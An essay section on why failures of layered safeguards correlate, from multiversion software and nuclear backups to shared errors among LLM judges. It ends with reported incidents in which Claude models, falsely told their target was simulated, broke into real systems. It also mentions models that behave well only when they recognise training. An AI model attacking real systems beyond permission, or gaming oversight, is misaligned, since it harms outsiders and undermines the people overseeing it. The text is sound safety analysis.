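Cov(θ_A, θ_B) = E[(θ_A − a)(θ_B − b)] = E[θ_A θ_B] − ab

If the layers fail independently within each situation, E[θ_A θ_B] is the chance that both fail, so

P(both fail) = ab + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

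The covariance is positive when the situations that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose that 1% of situations are novel and defeat each layer half the time, while the rest defeat each layer once in 10,000.

| | Novel situations (1%) | Ordinary situations (99%) | All situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given layer fails | 50% | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| Both layers fail | 25% | 0.000001% | 0.25% |

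An engineer who knew only the average failure rate of 0.51% would square it and expect both layers to fail in about one of every 38,000 situations. They actually both fail in one of every 400, about 96 times as often. When the first layer fails, the situation is almost certainly novel, so the second layer's chance of failing rises from 0.5% to 49%.

Adding a third layer of the same quality reduces the joint failure rate only to one in 800. If the layers failed independently, it would be one in 7.5 million. Making every layer perfect in ordinary situations would hardly help, because nearly all joint failures happen in the 1% of situations that are novel.

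The formula R = Σₖ fₖ × mₖ × qₖ avoids this error by multiplying the failure chances within each kind of event before adding the results. But engineers can apply it only to the kinds they have listed, and difficulty can still vary within a kind, for example between light and dense fog.

Measuring the joint failure rate directly is also impractical when that rate must be extremely low. By the rule of three, showing that two layers fail together less than once in a billion demands takes about three billion demands without a joint failure. A team that could run that many tests would not need to assume independence. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for systems that must be this reliable.

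Majority voting also makes failure more likely on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60% of programs get a certain input wrong, a majority vote among three programs fails on it 65% of the time, and a vote among 21 fails 83% of the time. Extra voters help only on inputs that most programs get right, and even then the gain can be smaller than independence would predict. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, which has no inputs that most programs get wrong, it takes 17 programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Five would be enough if the programs failed independently.

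### Layers that differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that everyone develops programs in the same way. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, replacing the variance with the covariance. If one method tends to fail where the other does well, the covariance shrinks. It can become negative, making the two layers together safer than they would be if they failed independently.

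In the example, suppose the novel situations come in two equally common kinds. One kind defeats layer A 90% of the time and layer B 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse. Each layer still fails in half of all novel situations, but both fail in 9% of them instead of 25%. The joint failure rate falls from one in 400 to about one in 1,100.

This is a useful gain, but the two layers still fail together 35 times as often as they would if they failed independently, because novel situations remain harder than ordinary ones for both. To make the covariance negative without changing either layer's average, each layer would have to miss fewer than about 0.26% of the situations that the other nearly always misses. Littlewood and Miller also calculated the covariance for real data, and found it positive in the Knight and Leveson experiment and negative in a second experiment, which Littlewood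 and colleagues call rather contrived.

A designer seldom knows in advance where each method will fail. The more unusual method may also be worse overall, so two different layers may fail together more often than two layers built with the better method. Physics-based and AI weather models are a promising pair because they work differently and both forecast well.

Airbus used deliberately different software versions in flight controls. Boeing decided against this for its 777, although it did use different kinds of processor. Keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and systems engineers, which helps to catch errors in the requirements. Such an error can make every version fail, however different the code.

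*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that Airbus's diverse flight controls had apparently had no critical failure by 2012. But in 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because its software handled errors in sensor data badly. That part of the software had no diverse backup, so the downstream versions could all receive the same wrong numbers, however different they were from each other.

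### A backup simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found that engineers may multiply two probabilities when a complex system is paired with a backup so simple that it might contain no relevant design fault. Their example was the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system has far fewer functions and does not depend on software.

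Let p_A be the chance that the primary system fails on a random demand, and p_B the chance that the backup is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

If the backup is perfect, the two systems can never fail together. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that it fails whenever the primary system does, so both fail with a probability of at most p_A. Whether the backup is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it does not make any given demand harder for the primary system. The probability that the backup is imperfect can therefore be multiplied by p_A without a covariance term.

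With p_A at one in 1,000 and p_B at one in 100, the bound is one in 100,000. Failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100 for two complex systems would not justify this figure, because the same difficult demands could defeat both. The bound is also an average over what the assessors don't know, so if the backup is in fact flawed, the plant may have no more protection than its primary system provides.

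The assessors' doubts about the two systems can still be linked. For example, they may worry that the engineers misunderstood the safety requirements, or that both systems rely on a faulty sensor. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for all such common causes:

P(both fail) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. In the example, this doubles the bound to two in 100,000. Making the primary system ten times as reliable would then lower the bound only to 1.1 in 100,000, so the engineers would do better to look for shared causes. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended the approach to backups that are only "quasi-perfect".

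The argument suits the Simplex architecture, which gives a learned controller a simple backup. It would fail if the backup were another neural network, because nobody could give good reasons to think that network will never fail. Even a simple backup has to be perfect as a whole, including its sensors.

### Errors that language models share

Writing many versions of a program used to be too expensive for most projects. Language models have made it cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with it again. Developers also have language models judge one another's work, often in panels. Both practices work best if the models make different mistakes.

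*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a separate comparison of 349 models, mostly on questions with ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

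Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across different companies and architectures. Replacing two weak models with two strong ones therefore reduces errors but makes the remaining ones more likely to be shared.

A judge that relies on its own answers will approve a model's mistakes when it makes the same ones. Suppose a model and its judge each get 20% of four-option questions wrong, and their errors overlap on 10% of the questions. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the judge approves wrong answers to 6% of all questions, which is 30% of the model's errors. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, the judge would approve only about 7% of the model's errors. In real comparisons, Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker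 than themselves, especially related ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel gains from its size. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli summarised the overlap in the judges' errors as an effective number of independent votes:

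n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. When the judges agreed unanimously, they were wrong about one time in 11. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels.

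Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the level of disagreement about each item explained only a small part of the gap. The result was similar on two other sets of sentences and on a test in which the judges chose the better of two answers.

Other panels do somewhat better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons between two AI systems, one system seemed significantly better until the researchers accounted for the judges' shared errors. They recommend measuring how much the judges' errors overlap on a small set of examples with trusted answers before relying on a panel.

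Littlewood and Miller's remedy would be to choose judges of different kinds. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The two kinds still made overlapping errors, even with the vendors' more advanced language models. Language models explicitly told to avoid one decision model's known weaknesses repeated nearly all its confident errors. The cause is unclear. The judges might share habits from training, or the people who supplied the correct answers might have followed unwritten conventions. The comparison covered only two decision models, so other designs might differ more.

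These studies mostly measure errors in answering and grading, not failures to stop a dangerous action. They are still a reason not to treat a second language model's approval as independent evidence of safety.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to alignment techniques, which are methods for keeping AI systems from causing harm. They compare seven techniques against seven failure modes (conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing) to see how much the techniques' failure modes overlap. If all the techniques had the same failure modes, combining them would add no protection.

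For example, developers can train a model on ratings from people or from another AI model. Both methods depend on the model continuing to behave well after training, so a model that behaved well only when it recognised training could defeat both. A tool that examines the model's internal activations does not depend on its behaviour in the same way and might still detect the problem. Dung and Mai's conceptual analysis can help developers choose techniques with different weaknesses, but it does not measure how often two techniques would fail together.

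### Tests that were not isolated

When engineers test an AI model's hacking ability, two safeguards should protect outsiders. The engineers isolate the test from the internet, and the model should refuse to attack a real system without permission. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which both safeguards failed and Claude models broke into real outside systems.

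Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were told their surroundings were a simulation. In fact, a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. As long as the isolation held, what they were told was true and an attack could not hurt anyone outside the test. The misconfiguration broke the isolation and made what they were told false at the same time. The engineers believed the test was isolated, so they had no reason to add other protection, and the models had been given a reason to treat real targets as part of an exercise.

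Suppose one test in 1,000 is accidentally connected to the internet, and a model knowingly attacks a real system in one case in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of one real attack per million tests. But if the instructions say the target is simulated, and the model attacks 90% of the time when told this, the true rate is about one in 1,100. The relevant qₖ is the chance that the model attacks after being falsely told the target is simulated. Testing whether it refuses to attack targets described as real does not measure that chance.

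The false description only partly excuses the models. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The second safeguard therefore had some information independent of the first, and a more careful model could have used it to stop. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which matters for any later layer that relies on people reading a record of what the model did.

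Four incidents are not enough to calculate how often a model's judgment fails, because the calculation also requires the number of accidentally connected tests in which a model noticed the problem and stopped. Developers could measure the failure rate more safely by building isolated tests that contain realistic signs of a connection to the outside world, then counting how often the model stops to ask.

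Another possible layer is a network filter that blocks every address outside an approved list. It works even if the model's assessment of its surroundings is wrong. But if the same engineer sets up the network and the filter from the same mistaken plan, one error could disable both.
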